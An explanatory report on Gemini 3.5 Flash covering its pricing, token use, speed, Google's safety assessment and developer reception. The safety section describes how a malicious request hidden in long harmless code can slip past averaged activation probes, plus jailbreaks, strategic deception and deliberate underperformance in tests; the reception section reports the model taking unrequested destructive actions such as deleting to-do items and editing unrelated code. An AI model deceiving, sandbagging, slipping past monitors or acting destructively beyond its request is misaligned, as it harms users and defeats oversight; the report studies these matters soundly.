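Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists three main prices for each model: one for input (what the developer's software sends), one for output (what the model writes, including its thinking) and one for cached input. Cached input is text Google's servers have recently processed and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and it costs a tenth as much as new input.

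| Model (US dollars per million tokens, 2026) | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $0.15 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $0.05 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer prompts | $4.00 | $0.40 | $18.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, at launch | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three times as much per token as Gemini 3 Flash and three quarters as much as 3.1 Pro. The price difference with 3.1 Pro was larger on long prompts, because 3.1 Pro's per-token price rose for long prompts and 3.5 Flash's did not. A prompt of 300,000 tokens cost 45 cents on 3.5 Flash and $1.20 on 3.1 Pro.

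Individual requests were cheap. The pelican drawing cost Willison just under 13 cents, almost all of it for output.

Google charged developers half the standard price for work that could wait and 1.8 times the standard price for priority treatment. From 1 July 2026, it also charged 10% extra for requests that didn't go through its global service, which matters to companies that have to keep data in a particular region. The first 5,000 Google searches each month were free. After that, each search cost 1.4 cents, as much as about 1,600 tokens of output, and the model could run several for a single question.

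### The cost of running the same tests

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job unless the models use similar numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis publishes what it pays to run each model through its Intelligence Index, and Willison collected the figures on launch day. Gemini 3.5 Flash at high thinking cost $1,551.60, compared with $892.28 for 3.1 Pro and $278.26 for Gemini 3 Flash. 3.5 Flash cost 74% more than 3.1 Pro despite its lower price per token.

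Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 1.74 times as much as 3.1 Pro at 0.75 times the price, so its billed use was about 2.3 times as high (1.74/0.75). It cost 5.58 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash at three times the price, so its billed use was about 1.9 times as high.

This works because all three models have the same proportions between their prices. Cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, and output costs six times as much. The bill for each is therefore

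cost = *p* × (*I* + 0.1*C* + 6*O*)

where *p* is the price of a million new input tokens, and *I*, *C* and *O* are the millions of new input, cached input and output tokens. Dividing the cost by *p* leaves the part in brackets, which measures use in a common unit. It comes to 1,034 million for 3.5 Flash, 446 million for 3.1 Pro and 557 million for Gemini 3 Flash.

The calculation assumes that Artificial Analysis paid standard prices, ran the same tests on each model, and was charged only for tokens. It also assumes that none of 3.1 Pro's prompts passed 200,000 tokens. If some did, 3.1 Pro used fewer tokens than calculated, and the true multiple is higher than 2.3.

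Almost all of the extra use behind the 2.3 multiple came from input. Artificial Analysis counted nearly the same number of output tokens for both models, 73 million for 3.5 Flash and 72 million for Gemini 3 Flash. At list prices, that output cost $657 and $216. The rest of each bill, about $895 and $62, must be input. After adjusting for the higher price, 3.5 Flash used nearly five times as much input as Gemini 3 Flash.

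### Why the input grew so much

The extra input came from agent tests, where 3.5 Flash took more turns, or rounds of tool use. It averaged 49 turns per task, compared with 45 for Claude Opus 4.7, 40 for GPT-5.4 and 23 for 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*.

Doubling the turns more than doubles the input, because the model has to receive the whole history again each time. Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent for a new sales chart. The instructions, tool list and first files take up 10,000 tokens, and each turn adds 2,000 more. Over *n* turns, the total input is

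10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

which comes to 736,000 tokens for 23 turns and 2,842,000 for 49. About twice as many turns need nearly four times as much input.

Caching makes this affordable. Without it, the input for 49 turns on 3.5 Flash would cost $4.26. With perfect caching, it would cost 57 cents, still more than twice the 24 cents for 3.1 Pro's 23 turns, even though 3.1 Pro has higher prices. Without caching, the tokens for the operating system in Google's demonstration would have cost at least $3,900, more than four times what Google reported.

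The extra turns, spent searching further and checking more, may have helped 3.5 Flash clearly beat 3.1 Pro on office tasks. A developer might reasonably pay 74% more for better work, but that is a bad bargain on tests where the two models tied.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is also cheaper than 3.1 Pro for a single answer with no tools. At list prices, Batra's essay cost about 1.9 cents on 3.5 Flash at medium thinking and 4 cents on 3.1 Pro. Developers could save money by switching from Pro to Flash for chat or summaries, but could easily end up paying more for long agent jobs.

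### How extra tokens eat into speed

Generating more tokens reduces a model's speed advantage, just as it reduces a price advantage. A model that generates tokens four times as fast but uses 2.3 times as many finishes its output only about 1.7 times as fast (4/2.3).

That figure is too pessimistic for the Artificial Analysis suite, where the extra tokens were mostly input. Models process input much faster than they generate output. When Batra gave 3.5 Flash a prompt of 524,037 tokens with one access code hidden in it, the model returned the code in 7.12 seconds at medium thinking. Each extra turn still adds a wait for the model and another for the tool.

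On DeepSWE, the test of longer coding jobs, 3.5 Flash wrote six times as many output tokens per task as GPT-5.5. At 280 tokens per second, it would need over 16 minutes to write them, while GPT-5.5 would need 11 minutes at 70 tokens per second. 3.5 Flash would therefore take longer despite its faster output, even before counting the time its tools took to run.

### Less than half the cost of which models?

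Google claimed in its launch post that 3.5 Flash could do long jobs "often at less than half the cost of other frontier models". Pichai gave reporters a figure of "about 1/3 to one half the cost".

The claim is right about list prices. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to LMMarketCap's *Google AI pricing*. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro API Cost* (2026). Both sources are price-comparison pages, not the companies' own lists. On these figures, 3.5 Flash cost 30% to 36% as much per token as the other two models. However, companies divide text into tokens differently, so per-token prices aren't exactly comparable.

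The cost of the whole test suite avoids that problem and also takes the amount of thinking into account. Willison lists two settings for each rival:

| Model and setting (May 2026) | Cost of the test suite | 3.5 Flash's cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, max effort | $5,117.14 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | $3,357.00 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | $1,551.60 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, non-reasoning, high effort | $1,217.23 | 127% |
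| GPT-5.5, medium | $1,199.14 | 129% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $892.28 | 174% |

Google's claim holds against both rivals at their most expensive settings, though only narrowly against GPT-5.5. But at the lower settings, both rivals were cheaper than 3.5 Flash.

The relevant row depends on the quality a developer needs. Pichai estimated that 3.5 Flash reached almost 90% of the performance of frontier models. A developer who can accept slightly less than the best quality could choose 3.5 Flash, but could also set GPT-5.5 to medium and pay 23% less. However, 3.5 Flash was set to high in this comparison, and it would presumably have cost less at medium.

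DeepSWE is closer to the long jobs Google had in mind, and its results don't support the claim against GPT-5.5. Both models cost a little over $7 per attempt, but 3.5 Flash succeeds less often, so its cost per solved task works out to about $20, compared with about $11 for GPT-5.5.

### The billion-dollar saving

Pichai also claimed that a top company, which might process about a trillion tokens a day, would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of its work from other frontier models to 3.5 Flash. That 80% comes to 292 trillion tokens a year, so the company would have to save at least $3.42 per million tokens.

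The saving depends on the mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis uses a blend of seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. That blend costs $1.31 per million tokens on 3.5 Flash and would cost $4.35 on GPT-5.5 if OpenAI also gave a 90% discount on cached input. At those prices, the company would save about $890 million a year, so Pichai's figure is only a little high for this mix.

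The larger weakness is the assumption that both models need the same number of tokens. If 3.5 Flash needed twice as many, the saving would fall to about $510 million. If it needed six times as many, as it did for output tokens on DeepSWE, the company would lose money by switching. Customers of that size also tend to negotiate discounts, so any calculation from list prices is rough.

### What Gemini 3.6 Flash changed

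Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026 and charged $7.50 per million output tokens, down from $9 for 3.5 Flash. The input price stayed at $1.50. Google also reported that the new model cut output tokens by 17% across the Artificial Analysis index and by as much as 65% on some tests, such as DeepSWE. Even with a 65% cut, it would use about twice as many tokens on DeepSWE as GPT-5.5.

Together, the lower price and the 17% cut in output tokens reduce the cost of output by 31%, since 0.83 × 7.50/9 is 0.69. The total cost fell by less because output is only part of it. Artificial Analysis measured a drop in the average cost per task from $0.59 to $0.50, which it calls about 18%, but the two figures give 15%.

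The gain in speed was larger. The average time per task fell from 2.7 minutes to 1.3, although output speed before launch was 304 tokens per second, only modestly higher than 3.5 Flash's launch speed of about 280. Together, the higher output speed and the 17% cut in output would make the model only about 1.3 times as fast. Part of the remaining gain may reflect 3.5 Flash's lower speed after launch. Fewer turns probably explain much of the rest, as Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists fewer reasoning steps, conversational turns and tool calls among the improvements.

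By late 2026, the price difference was much wider. Google had halved the price of 3.6 Flash until 31 December, to $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Output therefore cost less than half of what it had with 3.5 Flash in May.

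## How was its safety assessed before release?

Google assessed 3.5 Flash for severe risks mainly by relying on its February 2026 tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than running its full set of tests on the new model before release. It also ran some extra tests of hacking ability. In separate tests, 3.5 Flash broke Google's content rules somewhat less often than Gemini 3 Flash. Google was probably right that the model did not reach its danger thresholds, but it published too little in May for outsiders to check.

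### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a procedure for spotting models that could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April, a month before 3.5 Flash. The framework's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google works out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so, assuming no added safeguards.

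Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level, but only after deciding that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Each critical level has an alert threshold below it. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, so Google examines it more closely.

Google runs a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google bases this decision partly on the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. Google's framework sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" or "material".

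### The argument from Gemini 3.1 Pro

In the model card for 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind argues as follows:

1. Google fully tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time, and found that it did not reach any Critical Capability Level.
2. Compared with 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas that the framework covers.
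3. 3.5 Flash is therefore also unlikely to reach a critical level.

The safety argument depends mostly on the claim that 3.5 Flash added nothing meaningful. Google cited "our assessments" for this claim but didn't publish them. Meanwhile, Google advertised the model in its launch post as its strongest yet for agents and coding.

The two claims can both be true, because a model can get better at building web applications without learning anything about nerve agents. Weapons work depends heavily on expert knowledge, and 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than 3.5 Flash on tests of academic and factual knowledge. But hacking and AI research consist largely of coding and agent work, the areas where Google said the model had improved.

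Google ran extra tests on hacking but didn't report any on AI research. On MLE-Bench, where agents build machine-learning models, 3.5 Flash scored 49.7% and 3.1 Pro 42.6%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the successor's model card. That gap is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points. 3.5 Flash also tripled 3.1 Pro's score on DeepSWE, the test of longer coding jobs, which is stronger evidence of improvement. But it still failed nearly two thirds of those jobs, so it is a long way from automating a research team. Google's conclusion therefore looks sound, although its claim of no material increase looks doubtful.

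In the December 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable". The same argument would be harder to make for 3.5 Flash, which Google could hardly call less capable than 3.1 Pro.

It is also debatable whether 3.5 Flash counts as a later version of a tested model. It descends from Gemini 3 Flash, not from 3.1 Pro. The model card places it in the Gemini 3 series, but the launch post presents Gemini 3.5 as "our latest family of models". If 3.5 Flash was a new frontier model, Google's framework called for a full assessment. The framework allows the lighter check for models "not on the frontier", but Google was promising customers "frontier performance".

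### What Google found when it tested 3.1 Pro

The February tests covered five areas. In the model card for 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind gives a short result for each:

| Area | What a model must be able to do to reach the critical level | Result for 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected severe harm | Accurate, usable information, but too incomplete at critical stages | Not reached |
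| Cyber attacks | Help with major attacks enough to add to expected severe harm | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing beliefs, compared with non-AI material | Not reached |
| AI research | Greatly speed up AI progress, or automate a Google research team's work at similar cost | Average score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human solution | Not reached |
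| Misalignment | Understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to possibly undermine human control | Almost 100% on three awareness challenges, inconsistent on others | Not reached |

Google mostly tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode that does more reasoning than the ordinary model. This helps the argument for 3.5 Flash, because Google was comparing it with a strong version of 3.1 Pro. The exception was hacking, where Deep Think did considerably worse once Google took its running costs into account.

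Some of these results are less alarming than they sound. 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, which seems to put it ahead of human researchers. On one task it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. But the tasks take people hours, not months, and cover only a small part of a researcher's job. The model also gets many tries. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a set-up with 16 attempts of two hours each, with the best one usually counting.

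The manipulation result is less reassuring. To test Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same maximum odds ratio of 3.6, Google recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of the chatbot users did. Google considers this area exploratory, and the card for 3.1 Pro doesn't give the alert threshold.

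The February tests also didn't fully match the framework in force in May. That framework, version 3.1, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" harm that falls short of severe. The PDF edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) links to version 3.1 but discusses only the critical levels. One of the two new areas, stealth and situational awareness, closely matches a critical level that Google had already tested 3.1 Pro against. The other, a lower threshold for CBRN weapons, had no earlier equivalent, and Google's published argument for 3.5 Flash didn't address it.

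### The extra tests of hacking ability

Google calls the gap between an alert threshold and a critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. It couldn't assume this for hacking, because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold. It therefore tested 3.5 Flash separately and found that the model stayed below the critical level.

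Google published only that conclusion, without scores, a description of the tasks or the thinking level. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes how Google had tested hacking before. In those tests, the agent could run commands and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, each covering one part of a cyberattack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. That put it over the alert threshold. It then failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulated complete attacks, in which an agent might have to find a way in, explore the network and break into a second machine. Google's experts concluded that it was below the critical level. Outsiders don't know how many of the newer challenges Gemini 3.5 Flash could complete six months later.

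In July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reported that 3.5 Flash found 47 confirmed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 36 with the same number of calls. 3.5 Flash was clearly useful for finding security flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. But finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and the comparison didn't include 3.1 Pro, so we can't tell from it whether Google was right about the lack of new capabilities.

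The same post introduced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version that Google trained further to find and fix security flaws. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, in a pilot through its security agent CodeMender. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start while limiting misuse. Caution was warranted because the model had also written a reliable exploit for a flaw in one of Google's own services.

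### Did it break Google's content rules less often?

Google also uses automated tests to check whether a model's responses break its content policies. The model card gives the changes from Gemini 3 Flash:

| Test | 3.5 Flash compared with Gemini 3 Flash | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text responses | −3.9% | Better |
| Safety in multiple languages | −2.6% | Better |
| Safety of responses to images | 0% | No change |
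| Tone of refusals | +8.9% | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8% | Slightly worse |

A negative safety figure is an improvement, although the 3.5 Flash card doesn't say so. The card for 3.6 Flash labels the same safety tests and unjustified refusals "Lower is better" and tone "Higher is better", and it gives the changes in percentage points. A figure of −3.9% therefore means that Google's tests flagged about four fewer responses in every hundred.

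Google doesn't publish the rates themselves, so a fall of 3.9 points could mean that most violations were removed, if the rate started at 5%, or only about a tenth, if it started at 40%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the successor, lowered the multilingual rate by 5.45 points, so 3.5 Flash's rate must have been at least 5.45% on the July version of that test. This doesn't measure how often ordinary users saw harmful content, because companies usually fill such tests with difficult prompts, and Google's reviewers found that the losses they checked were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

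The increase in unjustified refusals is small, especially compared with the 10.4-point drop from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. But it seems inconsistent with Google's launch post, which said that stronger safeguards made the model less likely "to mistakenly refuse to answer safe queries". Google may have meant only queries about hacking and CBRN weapons, but it gave no figures for those.

Specialist teams within Google, separate from the model's developers, also tried to provoke harmful responses by hand, a practice called red teaming. They found that 3.5 Flash met the company's launch requirements for child safety, and that its content safety overall was similar to or better than Gemini 3 Flash's. They also looked for problems outside the formal policies, using 3.1 Pro as the comparison, and found no "egregious concerns". The card doesn't include the child-safety requirements or the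 number of failures.

### The safeguards Google announced at launch

Google devoted one short paragraph of the launch post to safeguards. It said it had strengthened protection against cyber misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse through new safety training and other measures. These include interpretability tools, which look inside the model to examine its reasoning before an answer reaches the user. The model card doesn't describe the tools and refers readers to the card for 3.1 Pro, which refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

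The tools may have been activation probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had already deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed theirs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a very small model trained to recognise the activations typical of, for example, a request for help with a cyber attack. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

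The probe scores each prompt. A low score lets the prompt through, and a high score triggers a safeguard. For scores in between, a second language model reads the prompt and decides. Kramár and colleagues needed the second model for about 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Long prompts are a problem for simple probes, which average the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a positive score indicates an attack, and someone hides a 50-token malicious request in 9,950 tokens of harmless code. If the malicious tokens score 10 each and the others −1, the average is

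(50 × 10 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.945

and the prompt passes as harmless. One of the improved probes uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, so the harmless code can't dilute the signal. This would be particularly useful for a model like 3.5 Flash that accepts a million tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found that their probing methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts. In July, Google released 3.6 Flash with stronger safeguards that it said made the model "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get around a model's safety measures. 3.5 Flash's resistance to jailbreaks presumably had considerable room for improvement.

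### What outsiders found

Few outsiders seem to have published safety tests of 3.5 Flash, and the available ones are small. McCallion's *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation* describes 14 short conversations with each of eight models from three companies. 3.5 Flash had two severe failures that didn't occur with the other companies' models. It gave a moral verdict on one side of a dispute after hearing very little about it, and it encouraged a user's sense of grievance.

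Other models had serious problems too. All eight reinforced a user's compulsive checking, and seven agreed to be a person's only support in a crisis. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than 3.5 Flash in the crisis conversation. McCallion concluded that the two Gemini models had distinct patterns of behaviour. The evidence from 14 conversations is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that one Gemini model will behave like another. This finding doesn't contradict Google's frontier argument, which is about the models' capabilities.

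3.5 Flash tied for the best safety result on a customer-support test by the vendor Adelante. It took one unsafe action in the first run, three in the second and two in the third. The test is narrow and provides little evidence about severe risks.

### Was it reasonable to rely on an older model?

There is a good practical case for not fully assessing every release. The full assessment of Gemini 3 Pro involved hundreds of participants, weapons experts and outside testing groups, and Google released four Flash models between May and September 2026. Repeating that work each time would be expensive and would often reveal very little. A developer that tests its strongest model thoroughly, leaves a safety margin and checks for large changes can spend more effort on the models that need it.

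The weakness is that Google alone decided whether the change was large enough to matter. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the clearer explanation of when Google reassesses a model. But the reviewer criticises the framework for limited external accountability, and for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

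Google's model card for 3.5 Flash doesn't report any outside testing. In 2025, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google judged that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's list of frontier safety reports still contained only the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

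Later evidence supports Google's conclusion about 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a full assessment, done in August, of a more capable model descended from 3.5 Flash. The newer model reached no critical or tracked level, so 3.5 Flash very probably didn't either. That includes the new CBRN level that Google had left out in May.

However, 3.7 Flash crossed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. Some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. The Flash models had therefore moved closer to a critical level within six months of the tests on 3.1 Pro. Google hasn't published anything showing how much of that change had already happened in 3.5 Flash.

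In September, Google DeepMind again relied on an older model to clear Gemini 3.8 Flash. The argument was stronger this time because the older model, 3.7 Flash, was 3.8 Flash's direct parent, and Google had fully tested it a month earlier. For the next generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives much more detail than 3.5 Flash's card, whose frontier safety assessment is three short paragraphs long. The report has separate sections on safeguards, independent testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

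## How did developers and reviewers receive it?

Reviewers liked the model's speed but disliked its price. Developers who gave it long coding jobs were often harsher, and many complained that it did far more than they had asked. In blind public votes, it came close to Google's Pro models but did not pass them. By July, much of the criticism was about Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June but had not released.

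### Praise for speed

Some launch coverage only repeated Google's claims. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026) gave the scores from the launch post and included no tests of its own.

*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article in The Batch, relied on independent data and was fairly positive, placing the model just behind the top models. Every model with a higher Intelligence Index score was substantially slower except Qwen 3.7 Max, which had come out that same week. The Batch said the speed might be worth the extra tokens for chatbots, search and agents that take many turns.

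Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Gemini 3.5 Flash was probably the best model at its speed, but saw no reason to choose it over Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when speed didn't matter (*Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, 22 May 2026).

Mowshowitz also collected about twenty reactions from other people, and the favourable ones mostly came from people using the model for short tasks. Conrad Barski said his dozens of small personal programs, which each make a few model calls, ran much faster and used so few tokens that the higher price didn't matter. Another user found the model much better than earlier Geminis at reading dials. A third was thinking of switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro at work because they found 3.5 Flash at least comparable at coding and much faster.

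Mowshowitz doubted that a Flash model had overtaken the Pro line, because it did much worse on other people's tests than on the ones Google listed. On WeirdML, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks, it was only slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash and far behind 3.1 Pro. It also did "catastrophically" badly on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. His criticism is a fair warning about Google's choice of tests, but it goes too far, because outside firms also measured large leads for 3.5 Flash over 3.1 Pro on financial and office work.

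### Complaints about price

Willison put the price rise in the title of his launch-day post. He saw it as part of a trend, since GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as Opus 4.6 after adjusting for a change in how it counts tokens. He suspected all three companies were testing how much developers would pay. The Batch concluded that the Flash name no longer implied a clear cost advantage for agent work.

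Price was the deciding factor for some developers. One, who posts as Tenobrus, said the model would have been extremely exciting at Gemini 3 Flash's input price of $0.50, and that they would have adopted it immediately for several uses.

Complaints on Google's own developer forum were angrier and less careful. One post, *Gemini 3.5 Flash is actively penalizing developers who write good, efficient prompts*, listed 3.1 Pro at half its standard price, which wrongly made 3.5 Flash look more expensive per token. But the post's main point was correct: Artificial Analysis had paid about 75% more to run its tests on 3.5 Flash than on 3.1 Pro.

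Another developer had spent months building a product on Gemini 3 Flash and feared for the business after a day with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The developer complained in *Gemini 3.5 Flash is not an upgrade* that the new model failed at mathematics the old one could do, cost three times as much, and had a lower default thinking level. Setting the level back to high might have fixed the mathematics, but it would have raised the bill further.

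### Too many words and too many actions

Willison asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it added sunglasses, which it labelled "Cool Retro Aviators" in the code. The extra detail was funny in a drawing, but developers liked it less when the model added things they hadn't asked for to their software.

Tenobrus said the fast output "basically doesn't matter" because the model made many unnecessary tool calls on almost every task. He also said it almost never asked for help when it got stuck, and he disliked its writing, which was full of emoji and exaggeration. Caleb Withers, who tried it in Antigravity, reported that it made overconfident assumptions and then took destructive actions nobody had requested, such as deleting items from a to-do list.

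On Google's forum, *Is Gemini 3.5 Flash Actually an Improvement?* describes a request for a small change to the width of a list. The model failed to make the change, altered unrelated parts of the project, and used up 40% of the developer's allowance. In *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a developer posted a log with more than 400 steps between a request and the complaint that the model was going in circles.

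After watching Google's operating system demonstration, the same developer had expected to see subagents but saw none. This may be because Google offered the agent team from that demonstration only as a research preview on its $200-a-month plan.

People usually post on a support forum because something has gone wrong, so these stories don't show how common the problems were. But they are consistent with test results. 3.5 Flash took about twice as many turns as 3.1 Pro in Artificial Analysis' agent tests, and it often repeated the same tool calls in CLASHarness, the test with conflicting reports from other agents.

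### Complaints about factual errors

Users disagreed about how often the model hallucinated. Tenobrus found that it frequently made up what acronyms stood for. Srivatsan Sampath, who used it for help with home plumbing, thought it hallucinated less than earlier Flash models.

Both could be right, depending on which model they had used before. On AA-Omniscience, 3.5 Flash gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Flash but more than 3.1 Pro, so former 3 Flash users would notice fewer made-up answers and former 3.1 Pro users would notice more.

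Vie, an OpenAI employee, also reported that the model lied a lot, but suspected the harness was at fault. Vie works for a competitor, so this report deserves less weight. Mowshowitz also complained about the model's old knowledge cutoff and noted that Gemini models tend to dispute what year it is.

### How Arena's blind votes work

Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. For example, the online shop's developer might ask for code that adds up last month's orders, then vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In the web development arena, visitors compare two working web pages instead of two pieces of text.

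Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between them, so models several places apart can be almost equally popular.

Hiding the names stops visitors from favouring a company they like, but they can still prefer a wrong answer that is confident and neatly arranged.

The Batch reported 3.5 Flash's positions as of 24 May 2026:

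| Arena leaderboard | Position | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Text, all requests | 9th | 1,480 |
| Text, mathematics only | 1st | 1,521 |
| Text, coding only | 31st | 1,507 |
| Web development | 10th | 1,506 |

Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 held the top three places in both the text and web development arenas. According to Mowshowitz, 3.5 Flash was slightly behind both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the text arena.

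The model's first place in mathematics is hard to reconcile with the forum developer's report that it was worse at mathematics than Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking reflects many people's votes, so it is better evidence of how the model did on typical questions than one developer's complaint. But the developer was asking for PhD-level work, and voters who can't solve a problem themselves may not notice a mistake in the answer.

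### Why it was 31st in coding

Gemini 3.5 Flash had a higher rating for coding (1,507) than overall (1,480), but it ranked much lower for coding, with thirty models above it compared with eight overall. Ratings in different categories aren't comparable, because each depends on how the other models did on the same kind of request.

Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly matched GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but ranked 31st in Arena, probably because the two tests measure different things. On Terminal-Bench, the model can run its code, read the error message and try again, and automatic tests decide whether the job is done. The number of attempts and the quality of its explanations don't affect the score. In Arena's text chat, the model answers without running the code, and a person decides whether they like the answer.

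3.5 Flash's main strength as an agent was persistence, which is little help in a single answer. Its wordy, excitable style didn't hurt its Terminal-Bench score but could easily lose votes, because a developer choosing between two correct programs will probably prefer the short one with a clear explanation.

The 31st place is a reason to doubt that 3.5 Flash was a good choice for quick coding questions in a chat window, but it doesn't show that 30 models were better at fixing software. The web development ranking is closer to a test of finished software, and the model's tenth place there matches its position on Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench.

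### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

When Google launched 3.5 Flash, it said it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to releasing it the following month, so many people saw Flash as a stopgap. Mowshowitz described it as Google's universal model until 3.5 Pro arrived.

Google did not release 3.5 Pro in June. It updated the model's training data late that month to improve its coding, but the results fell short of expectations, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (2026). On 21 July, Google released three smaller models and said only that 3.5 Pro was in testing with partners and would be widely available when ready. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen nearly 6% since the previous Thursday, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*,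 though the delay may not have been the main reason.

Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared on Arena in July and disappeared after about 30 minutes, according to a user whose screenshots the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). The user had time for one drawing test. On 11 August, the same site reported that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model and would start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap.

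Customers lost patience waiting for Gemini 3.5 Pro. In the forum thread *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, a former subscriber reported getting more done in two months with OpenAI's Codex, on a $20 plan, than in a year of paying for Google's service. A long-time subscriber had no plans to cancel but wanted a thinking model other than 3.1 Pro. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) recounts that Meta's chief AI officer mocked Google in early September, posting "gemini who?" after Meta's new model passed all of Google's on the Intelligence Index.

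Shao also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Flash models need less computing power to modify, so several teams could try different ideas on them at once. If the report is right, Flash's rapid progress helped make 3.5 Pro redundant.

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. It unveiled Gemini 4 Argon instead on 30 September, and *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that 3.5 Pro, promised for June, "never came out". Google's API changelog lists Argon's general release on 13 October and has no entry for 3.5 Pro.

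### What Pichai said in July

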